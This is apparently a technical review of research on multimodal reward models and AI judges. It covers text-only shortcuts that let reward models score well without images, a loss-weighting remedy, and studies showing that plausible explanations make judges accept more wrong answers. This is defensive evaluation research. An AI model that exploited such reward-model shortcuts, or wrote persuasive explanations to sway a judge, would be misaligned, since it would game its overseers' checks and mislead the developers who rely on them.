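Accuracy averages 91.4% when the training and test data come from the same dataset, and 68.1% in the six out-of-distribution combinations. The gap is most extreme for the POVID model, which makes no mistakes on POVID but does no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

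Some of the drop could come from differences in labeling criteria. Li and colleagues assume that all three datasets are meant to favor faithful and helpful answers, but GPT-4V's ratings and human corrections may not agree on every pair. Such differences can hardly explain the POVID model's result on RLHF-V, since the preferred answer in both datasets is the one with fewer hallucinations.

The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the drop. Using all 79,258 VLFeedback prompts instead of 3,000 raised average accuracy on the other two datasets only from 78.8% to 79.3%. This check equalises the number of prompts but not the number of pairs. Four answers can form up to six pairs, so 3,000 prompts may still supply more pairs than POVID has.

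### Removing the images

To find out how much the images contributed, Li and colleagues trained a second set of reward models without images, starting from the same weights. They then tested both sets with and without images. In this table, the training and test data always come from the same dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
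| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The second row shows that the text alone predicts most of the labels in all three datasets. On RLHF-V, the score is 1.5 points higher with the images. With 400 test prompts, the sampling error of a score near 87% is about 1.7 points, so this difference doesn't establish that the images helped.

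The last row shows that models trained with images keep most of their accuracy when the images are removed. They do slightly worse than the models trained without images, which suggests that they learned to use the images a little. The gap could also arise because input without an image differs from what they were trained on.

Raw accuracies can make a model look less dependent on images than it is, because guessing alone gives 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, corrects for this by comparing only the accuracy above chance:

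$$R = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is the accuracy without images, $a_{\text{image}}$ is the accuracy with them, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Before the correction, a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to keep about the same share of its accuracy without images on two sets of questions, BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.85). After the correction, the shares were 0.27 and 0.66.

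With chance accuracy $c$ at 50%, the reward models trained with images keep 88% of their accuracy above chance on VLFeedback, 98% on POVID and 93% on RLHF-V when tested without images. Guessing therefore doesn't explain their high scores.

Whether a model needs the image also depends on the test questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that Gemma-3, a general model, keeps about three quarters of its accuracy without images on ordinary free-form questions from a training collection, but scores zero on a task designed to require the image. A reward model that does well without images on VLFeedback might likewise fail without them on better-designed pairs.

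As with translated pairs, many verdicts can change even when accuracy drops only slightly. The RLHF-V model is wrong on 13.0% of pairs with images and 15.7% without them, so removing the images changed between 2.7% and 28.7% of its verdicts. Li and colleagues don't report the actual share.

### What gives the POVID answers away

A text-only model could use answer length as a shortcut. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. But on POVID, the best length-only rule, always picking the shorter answer, would get at most 68.5% of pairs right, whereas the text-only model gets 99.5%.

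Li and colleagues checked this by removing test pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as the rejected one was. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. Balancing length removes the benefit of preferring long or short answers but leaves every other difference in wording.

In POVID, such a difference arises because the rejected answers are made by adding hallucinations to standard answers, which often brings in description unrelated to the question. If the question is what colour a bus is, the chosen answer might be "The bus is red", while the rejected one adds that a man with an umbrella is standing beside it. Someone without the photograph can't check whether the man is there, but can still notice that the question didn't ask about him.

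A simple calculation shows how strongly the Bradley-Terry loss can reward this cue. Suppose irrelevant description appears only in the rejected answer in 60 of 100 pairs, only in the chosen answer in 2, and equally in both or neither in the rest. If the reward model can use no other feature, the penalty that minimises the loss is

$$\ln\frac{60}{2} \approx 3.4$$

An answer with irrelevant description then scores 3.4 points lower, whether or not the description is true. When only one of the two answers includes such description, the model assigns a 97% probability that the other is better.

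Li and colleagues tested this by slightly rewording both answers in a POVID example. The chosen answer was still better, but neither the model trained with images nor the text-only model scored it higher. One example can't show how common this failure is, but it illustrates how a model with 100% accuracy on POVID could do so badly on RLHF-V, where people corrected a model's mistakes and the same cue may not mark the worse answer.

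Experiments with the newer Qwen3-VL also show that how rejected answers are produced determines what a reward model learns. Li, Fan and colleagues, who trained scoring heads on edited captions, also trained one with human captions as the chosen answers and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. This head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and picked captions with more hallucinations in every best-of-N test. The two kinds of caption differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy, so the head could separate them without relying on accuracy.

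Their edited captions avoid most of these differences and are only about 5% shorter than the originals on average. The 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions still developed their opposite length preferences, with correlations between score and answer length of −0.57 and +0.44 in repeated runs.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

The accuracies without images show that the text is enough on familiar data. To test whether text cues mislead the reward models on other data, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They take a reward model trained with images and a text-only model trained on the same pairs. The text-only model divides an out-of-distribution test set into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. SFD is the difference in the other model's accuracy on the two parts:

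$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only wrong}}$$

Suppose the text-only model gets 240 of 400 pairs right. The model with images gets 204 of those 240 right (85%), but only 72 of the other 160 (45%). The SFD is 40 points, although overall accuracy is 69%.

Across the six out-of-distribution combinations, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model's scores depend mainly on text-only shortcuts, even when it has the image.

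But the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong may simply be harder. Two reward models could share no shortcut and still each get 95% right on an easy half of the pairs and 55% right on a hard half. If their mistakes are independent within each half, the second model will be right on 80% of the pairs that the first gets right and 59% of those it gets wrong, an SFD of 21 points. An SFD of 14.2 is therefore weak evidence of a shared shortcut.

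Difficulty can't so easily explain an SFD of 57.5. Accuracy on the pairs that the text-only model gets right can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on the pairs it gets wrong is at most 42.5%. A reward model that could only guess on those pairs would be right about half the time. To do worse, it has to prefer the wrong answer systematically, and on the same pairs as the text-only model. Wrong labels could also have this effect, because both models would count as wrong on a pair with its labels reversed, but a gap this large would require many wrong labels.

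In an appendix, Li and colleagues compare SFD to worst-group accuracy, an established measure of how accurate a model is on the group of test items where it does worst. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may fail on cows in a desert. The researchers argue that SFD separates dependence on text from other weaknesses in the same way.

This reply doesn't settle the question of difficulty. The background defines the group in the cow example, and anyone can check it without the classifier. SFD instead uses another model's mistakes to define the group, which can therefore include hard, ambiguous and mislabelled pairs as well as pairs with a misleading cue. The appendix has no comparison that separates these kinds of pairs.

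One could control for difficulty by splitting the test set with a second model that is also trained on images but uses a different random seed. If difficulty is the main cause of the gap, the gap should be about as large as when the text-only model is used to split the set. A more direct test would use pairs in which the only error concerns something visible in the image.

### Weighting the pairs that need the image

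Instead of trying to clean the datasets, Li and colleagues changed how much each pair counts in training. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the model with images on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss of the text-only model, the weight of the pair is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}}$$

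The model with images then trains on $w\mathcal{L}$ instead of $\mathcal{L}$. Training treats $w$ as a constant, so neither model can lower its loss by changing $w$.

Suppose the text-only loss on a pair is 1.2 and the loss with the image is 0.3. The text-only model ranks the pair in the wrong order, the model with the image ranks it correctly, and the weight is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. If the text-only loss on another pair is 0.1 and the loss with the image is still 0.3, the weight is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Ordinary training would count the two pairs equally, but with these weights the first pair, which can't be ranked correctly from the text alone, counts 3.2 times as much as the second.

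The weight depends on the ratio of the losses, not their size. It is 0.5 whether both losses are 0.1 or both are 1.2. A pair therefore gets no extra weight just because both models have a high loss on it, so the objection about difficulty applies less to this method than to SFD.

Li and colleagues justify the weight with information theory. Let $H(Y \mid T)$ be the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains given the text $T$, and let $\rho$ be the share of that uncertainty which the image removes. The uncertainty given both text and image is then $(1-\rho)H(Y \mid T)$. If the average losses are close to these two uncertainties,

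$$w \approx \frac{H(Y \mid T)}{H(Y \mid T) + (1-\rho)H(Y \mid T)} = \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

This gives 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it settles the matter completely. It can't give the 0.25 weight from the earlier example, because on average an ideal model never does worse with more information. A real model can do worse on a single pair. The derivation therefore explains the method's general tendency but not the weight of each pair.

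The text-only copy is needed only during training. Afterwards, users run the model with images like an ordinary reward model, with no extra computation. Li and colleagues suggest that other weaknesses could be treated the same way, for instance by replacing the text-only copy with one that sees only the background of each image.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to shortcuts in reward models. It rewords answers without changing their meaning, measures how much the margin shifts and whether the preference flips, and gives pairs with large effects less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. The method doesn't need a second kind of input that can be removed, but it can only reveal cues that the rewording disturbs.

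### What the weighting achieved

With the weights, average accuracy across the six out-of-distribution combinations rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on matching test data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Some loss on matching data is expected because a shortcut helps there. SFD also fell in all six combinations, but this is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy because the method was designed to emphasise pairs that a text-only model gets wrong.

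The method also helped smaller versions of InternVL2, but less. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter version, 6.8 points for the 4-billion version and 10.4 points for the 8-billion version. Without the weights, all three did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V, so a larger model alone didn't solve the problem.

Giving the reward model more visual detail helped a little. InternVL2 divides an image into pieces before encoding it, and Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces. Raising the maximum generally improved out-of-distribution accuracy for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but SFD hardly fell between 6 and 12 pieces.

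They also tested whether the reward models select better answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and each reward model picked one. GPT-4o graded the picks on MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench, and MMHal-V. MM-Vet tests several visual skills, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also sees the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
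| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, weighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, weighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, weighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The weighted model does better in all nine comparisons. In three cases, selecting with a standard model gives worse results than not selecting, and the weighted model avoids this each time. Li and colleagues also report that the weighted models hold up better as the number of candidates grows. More candidates make it more likely that one will score highly because of a flaw in the reward model.

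Some of the differences are small, such as 0.6 points on MM-Vet for POVID, and LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions. The choice of training data matters more than the weights in most cases. The standard VLFeedback model beats the weighted models trained on the other two datasets in five of six comparisons, and the exception is a difference of 0.01 on MMHal-V.

The experiment doesn't show that better visual grounding caused these improvements. Reducing the weight of easy pairs might help even if the weights didn't come from a text-only model. A comparison with weights from a smaller model that receives the images would test this. Li and colleagues also don't report how much accuracy the weighted models lose without the images. If these models use images more, they should lose more than 2.8 points.

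### Newer models and shared training data

InternVL2-8B dates from 2024, and newer vision-language models may make better use of images. Results in *DT2IT-MRM* suggest that good performance on data like the training set can still be misleading. The study trained a separate scalar reward model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, on each of several datasets. The model trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons, scored 94.7% on the MM-RLHF benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, close to guessing. The model trained on the same number of pairs from the study's own dataset scored 77.1% and 75.9% on the same two benchmarks.

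VL-RewardBench is therefore not simply too hard for this kind of reward model. But the comparison doesn't show that text-only shortcuts caused the low score, because differences in subject matter, label quality or overlap between training and test pairs could also have contributed.

To avoid differences in style, *DT2IT-MRM* has one model write all the candidate answers to a prompt. If all the answers are good, it adds noise to the image and has the same model answer again. This makes it harder to tell the answers apart by author, though a model given a noisy image may still write more vaguely.

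They also cleaned existing datasets, including POVID and VLFeedback, partly by keeping pairs whose labels matched their current reward model's ranking. This filter can remove wrong labels, but it keeps pairs containing text-only shortcuts that the reward model has already learned. The weighting method, by contrast, reduces the influence of pairs that can be judged from the text alone.

Kumar and colleagues found that removing images had a much larger effect on a newer judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They gave it pairs from the editing and reasoning parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2 with the correct images, images from other pairs, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance with either the wrong images or the blank square.

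This doesn't contradict the results for InternVL2. The judge had no preference training from which to learn a dataset's shortcuts, and it was prompted to describe the images before judging. In the editing pairs, the answers themselves are pictures, so blanking the images removes what the judge has to compare. On the reasoning pairs, the judge scored only 55.1% with the same prompt and the correct images, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

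The datasets that Li and colleagues tested are also common in benchmarks. VL-RewardBench takes pairs from all three, so a reward model trained on POVID could recognise the style of POVID's edits in the benchmark, even if identical pairs were removed from its training data. The *DT2IT-MRM* reward model, whose training data includes cleaned POVID pairs, scores 91.3% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and 63.0% on its general ones. That gap may reflect real skill at spotting hallucinations, familiarity with how the pairs were made, or both. Scoring the same pairs without images would help to distinguish these explanations.

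LLaVA-Critic may have a similar problem. Of its 40,100 comparison pairs, 30,700 come from VLFeedback and RLHF-V, where the text-only models predicted about 85% of the labels. Li and colleagues didn't test LLaVA-Critic, and their result may not carry over to it. LLaVA-Critic also learned from scores for single answers and from explanations that can refer to the picture.

LLaVA-Critic-R1 has less of this protection because it learned only from the comparisons and their labels. Anyone with the weights can remove the images from held-out VLFeedback and RLHF-V pairs and test whether either critic stays as accurate.

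## Judges that see the image and still follow the text

Removing the image shows whether a judge needs it, but not what the judge does when the image contradicts an answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, where the image is a table of Nobel Prize winners by country and decade and the question is how many more winners Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table lists 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy, so the correct answer is 7. The answer being judged uses 7 and 3 and arrives at 4.

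Flex-Judge-VL-7B, an open judge, correctly read from a table that Canada had 8 winners and Italy 1, and wrote down the difference of 7. It then quoted different figures from the answer it was judging, called that answer accurate and gave it 5 out of 5. A human annotator had given it 1. Better vision wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the judge had already written down the numbers it needed.

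### Two sources of error

A judge can accept a false claim about an image because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly and doesn't use what it read. Park and colleagues use the term perceptual judgment bias for both. With $s(r)$ for the score of answer $r$, the judge makes an error on a pair when

$$s(r_{\text{visually wrong}}) \geq s(r_{\text{correct}})$$

Equal scores count as an error, so a judge can fail this test without ever preferring the wrong answer.

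To separate misperception from reliance on the text, Park and colleagues took correct answers to questions from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and made a copy of each in which only the visual claims were wrong. The judge compared the two versions and separately answered a direct question about the visual fact. If it got both wrong, they attributed the error to misperception. If it answered the direct question correctly but still misjudged the pair, they concluded that it had followed the answer's text over what it perceived.

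The table gives errors as a percentage of all pairs. Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge from Flex-Judge to reduce these errors.

| Judge | Errors with the visual question wrong | Errors with the visual question right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

For all three judges, more than half of the errors occur on pairs where the judge answered the visual question correctly. Misperception may cause fewer errors only because it happens less often. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the visual question correctly for 80 of 100 pairs, for example, it would err on 16.4 of those 80 pairs, or about 21%, and on 14 of the other 20, or 70%.

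### Whether a direct question shows what the judge saw

Answering a direct question is easier than judging because the question specifies what to look for, whereas a judge has to work out which of an answer's claims need checking. A model could correctly answer how many winners Canada had, yet never look at that part of the table while judging. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar result from another study, in which a model invented objects in long image descriptions but correctly said they were absent when asked about them directly.

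The answer's text can also change what a judge reports seeing. In another of Park and colleagues' examples, the question is how many hospital beds Russia has per 1,000 people, and the answer gives 8.2. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking listed Russia at 8.2 among the chart's values and scored the answer 5 out of 5. Perception-Judge found no bar for Russia, and the human annotator had scored the answer 1. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking might have read the chart correctly if it hadn't already seen the number in the answer.

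Lucky guesses also make it harder to tell whether a model failed to see something or saw it and failed to use it. On a yes-or-no question, a model that sees nothing still guesses right half the time, and its later errors then count as failures to use what it saw.

The 16.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore probably include both cases where the judge identified the fact but didn't use it and cases where it never checked. The Nobel Prize example is clearer evidence of the first kind, because the correct numbers and the verdict are in the same response. Counting such responses would give a better estimate of how often this happens than asking a separate question, at least for judges that write out their reasoning.

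### How an explanation changes the verdict

Another approach keeps the judging task the same and changes only the accompanying text. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Each judge received an image, a question and a candidate answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer, and chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main test has 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations.

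| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

On average, deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than ordinary justifications. Developers often ask models to explain their answers, so judges will receive justifications even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

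The judges rejected fewer answers of both kinds. To find out whether they had also become worse at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two things from the readiness to say yes. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_c$ the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big)$$

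The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the judge accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the table's averages, $d'$ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61 with ordinary justifications, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Across individual judges, $c$ also falls clearly on average, with no clear change in $d'$.

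Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that the judges now accept about 70% of the wrong answers instead of 58%.

How much harm the shift does depends on how a developer uses the judge. A filter that keeps every accepted answer will keep more wrong ones. If the judge instead compares two answers that both come with explanations, shifts of the same size would cancel, as a constant language bonus does within one prompt. The cancellation follows from the formulas, but the main experiment tested only single answers.

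A judge accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers it had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added to them. With generic text that gave no support for the answer, it accepted 10%, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the change. The judge had already rejected these answers in the same task with the same image, which is stronger evidence that it could perceive the relevant details than a correct reply to a separate question would be.

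Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers came without explanations, and 77% when they came with persuasive explanations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points when the explanations were added. The explanations had a smaller effect than on the main test, so knowing the answer seems to protect a judge somewhat.

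Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions to the pattern, rejecting more wrong answers with explanations than without. Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with ordinary justifications, but explanations made it more accepting on a separate test of visual grounding. Open models shifted most, by about 20 points on average. The judges did use the images, since replacing them with blank ones lowered $d'$ in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

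### When the image is missing or belongs to another question

If a judge bases its verdict on the image, its score should fall when the image is removed. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this with 26 models and 1,804 samples, most of which use images from 29 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions for the images, and human reviewers removed those that someone could answer without seeing the image. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores the same answer again after one of nine changes to the question or image.

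Five of the changes take away or replace evidence that the judge needs. For these, the measure is the share of the possible reduction that the judge makes when its score goes from $y$ to $\hat{y}$:

$$\text{BD} = \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

The other four changes shouldn't affect the score, so the measure rewards stability:

$$\text{BC} = 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}$$

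BD is 0.75 if the score falls from 9 to 3, and 0.125 if it falls from 9 to 8. A fall from 9 to 8 after a harmless change gives a BC of 0.875. Higher is better for both measures. The averages in the table cover all the models, including some both with and without a reasoning mode.

| Bias type | Change | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominance | A black picture replaces the image | BD | 0.29 |
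| Image dominance | The question disappears | BD | 0.32 |
| Response dominance | Both question and image disappear | BD | 0.55 |
| Instruction misalignment | The question comes from another sample | BD | 0.98 |
| Image misalignment | The image comes from another sample | BD | 0.52 |
| Detailed description | The question gains a caption of the image | BC | 0.86 |
| Unnecessary image | A text-only task gains an unrelated image | BC | 0.91 |
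| Visual transformation | The image changes in orientation, colour or sharpness | BC | 0.84 |
| Text insertion | The question or its keywords appear on the image | BC | 0.87 |

Judges almost always detect when an answer belongs to a different question, which they can do from the text alone. They are much worse at detecting a missing image. When both the question and the image are removed, leaving only the answer, the judges lower the score by little more than half of the possible amount.

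The size of the reduction varies enormously between models, including closed ones. The table shows BD for the three changes that affect the image.

| Judge | Type | Black image | Wrong image | No question or image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | closed | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| o3 | closed | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
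| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | open | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | open | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | open | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | open critic | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | open critic | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

General ability doesn't explain these differences. GPT-5, a close relative of GPT-5.1, was only 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Multimodal RewardBench 2. LLaVA-Critic-72B agrees with people more often than the 7B version but reacts less to a missing or wrong image. A reasoning mode usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.54 to 0.68 on black images. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary version.

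Lee and colleagues also average all nine measures into one score per model, which makes weak judges look better than they are. A judge that gave every answer the same score would average 0.44, because it would get 0 on the five BD types and 1 on the four BC types. GPT-5.1 averages 0.62 and LLaVA-Critic-7B averages 0.65, which are not so far above that.

Two examples show how judges justify high scores without the evidence. In the first, the question requires a calculation with numbers from the image. The judge praised the answer's reasoning as relevant to the image when the image was present. When it was missing, the judge still rated the answer highly because the calculation was sound, without checking where the numbers came from.

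In the second, the question is whether the figures in a note add up to the total budget in a financial report. Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge recognised that the picture was unrelated, but wrote that this didn't affect the task and checked only whether the answer was consistent with itself.

The lack of an option to abstain doesn't explain most of the high scores. A black picture can look like a technical fault for which the answer isn't to blame, and a judge with only a scale from 1 to 10 has no way to report that it can't decide. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three judges the option of declining to score. GPT-5 mini used it for 17% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B for 6.5%. On the remaining samples, their average BD for missing evidence was even lower than before, falling from 0.31 to 0.18 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

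### Training on answers that differ only in what they claim to see

Judges can look well grounded on ordinary test pairs because the worse answer often has faults besides false visual claims. Park and colleagues tested this with a second set of copies that contain both faulty reasoning and false visual claims. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge picked the correct answer over these copies more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was more than 10% lower when only the visual claims were wrong.

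A judge could exceed 80% without using the image. If it detects faulty reasoning in 70 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 30, it will get 85% right. On pairs where the reasoning is intact and only the visual claim is false, the same judge can do no better than 50%.

To train Perception-Judge, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers from MMPR, a public collection of preference pairs for vision-language models. They kept preferred answers that matched the known solution. A strong vision-language model such as GPT-5 then listed three to six visual details that matter to the question but don't appear in its text, such as the number of objects or the colour of a cube. The model rewrote each answer twice, once with false visual details and the original line of reasoning, and once with false details and faulty reasoning. Park and colleagues dropped rewrites that still reached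 the correct result.

The judge scores all three answers, and a program checks their order. The target is the correct answer first, the visually wrong one second and the doubly wrong one last. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{k}{3}$$

where $k$ is the number of swaps between neighbours that would put the judge's ranking in the target order. The right order gets 1, one swap gives 2/3, two give 1/3, and the reverse order gets 0. A response in the wrong format also gets 0.

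Park and colleagues describe $k$ as a weighted edit distance (edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another). The weighting is essential because ordinary edit distance is 2 for every wrong order of three items, so a ranking with a single swap would get the same reward as a complete reversal.

A judge that recognises faulty reasoning but ignores the image can still average 5/6 under this reward by putting the doubly wrong answer last and guessing between the other two. The incentive to use the image comes from GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If three of five attempts find the right order and two swap the first two answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3, which GRPO normalises to about 0.82 for the correct attempts and −1.22 for the others. The attempts differ only in whether they recognised the false visual claim, so training rewards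 recognising it.

Training lowered Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors where the judge answered the visual question correctly fell by 46%, and those where it answered incorrectly fell by 29%. Training thus improved the judge's use of visual information more than its perception. Perception-Judge still makes both kinds of error. For example, it approved an answer claiming that a man in a photograph held a plate at 90 degrees, although a human annotator had rated the answer 1 out of 5. Park and colleagues attribute such cases to the limited spatial perception of current models.

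The drop to 14.3% is harder to interpret because the test copies seem to have been produced in much the same way as the training data. The judge may have learned text-only shortcuts, such as traces of the rewriting model's wording. Scoring the test pairs without images would help check this, but the published results don't include that test.

### How much of the improvement transfers

The same training helped much less on an outside test. It improved accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.8 points, excluding ties, on the human-labelled pairs of MLLM-as-a-Judge, which cover 14 datasets.

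| Starting judge | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-32B | 69.4 | 70.9 |

The 4-billion-parameter version of Perception-Judge roughly matches LLaVA-Critic-7B (68.9%), which was trained on far more data. This is partly because its base model is newer and was only 2.6 points behind before this training. The 7B version gained 5.9 points on COCO photographs and 3.1 on mathematics, but lost 1.8 on charts.

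An ablation suggests that the special training data explains little of this transfer, since ordinary preference pairs produced most of the gain. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge in three ways, each with 10,000 samples. Ordinary MMPR pairs raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%, pairs with the edited answers raised it to 64.4%, and the full ranking of three answers raised it to 64.8%.

Small gains on human-labelled pairs don't prove that the remedy fails, because people prefer answers for many reasons and only some pairs depend on a false visual claim. But MLLM-as-a-Judge is the only outside benchmark that Park and colleagues report, so it is unknown whether Perception-Judge would do better on VL-RewardBench, where most pairs depend on hallucinated details, or would give lower scores when the image is missing.

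### Writing down observations before the verdict

Kumar and colleagues suspect that judges use the image less as they write. Earlier studies found that vision-language models pay less attention to image tokens as their output grows, and a judge normally gives its scores at the end. Kumar and colleagues therefore have their judge, MJ1, describe the images first. It then lists the claims in each answer, checks each claim against its description, compares the answers on a set of criteria and gives the two answers different scores from 1 to 10.

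They first tried this procedure as a prompt, without any training, on 500 pairs from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. With 500 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the second gain could be chance. The prompt also includes detailed criteria for each task, which may have contributed to the gains.

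Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on examples of the procedure, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward has three parts: up to 0.2 for the format, 1 for the correct preference and 1 for consistency. To check consistency, they swap the two answers, along with what the judge wrote about each, and delete its comparison and scores. The judge then rewrites only the comparison and scores, and gets the consistency reward if it still prefers the same answer in its new position.

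This reward mainly targets position bias. Before Kumar and colleagues introduced it, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second during training, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it chose the two almost equally often.

It is less certain whether the reward also improves visual grounding. The swapped version keeps the judge's original description of the images, so a judge could invent a description, reason consistently from it and pass the check. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely. They also found that an untrained model was less consistent when given images from other pairs than when given a blank square. A description of the wrong scene conflicts with the claims in the answers, while an invented one may agree with them. Consistency therefore partly reflects how well the image matches the text, but an invented description could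 still earn the reward.

After training, MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. It beat Gemini on images generated from text (80.2% to 74.4%) and edited images (78.1% to 74.9%), but trailed on text interleaved with pictures (73.5% to 76.4%) and reasoning (76.4% to 79.5%). The overall score is strong for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

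The result doesn't show how much the observations contributed. The prompt alone added 1.7 to 3.8 points, and the rest of the 18.5-point gain came with training on up to 70,000 pairs. Most of those pairs concern generated or edited images, the two areas where MJ1 beats Gemini. Kumar and colleagues don't report a run that trains the same model on the same pairs without the observation step, so the effect of the procedure can't be separated from that of the data.

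### Which failure each remedy addresses

The main remedy for misperception is a better vision model. If a judge writes down its observations, someone who checks its reasoning can spot a misreading, but the judge will still base its verdict on it. Perception-Judge's training reduced these errors by less than a third, and its failure on the angle of the plate suggests that the training can't teach a judge to see what its base model can't.

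Perception-Judge has the most direct evidence of reducing cases where a judge sees something in the image but doesn't use it in its verdict. Park and colleagues measured this failure separately, and it fell by almost half. MJ1's procedure should also help, since the judge has to compare each claim with its own description of the image. In the Nobel Prize example, the judge would have to write that 7 and 3 don't match the 8 and 1 it read in the table. It could still ignore the mismatch when scoring, and Kumar and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

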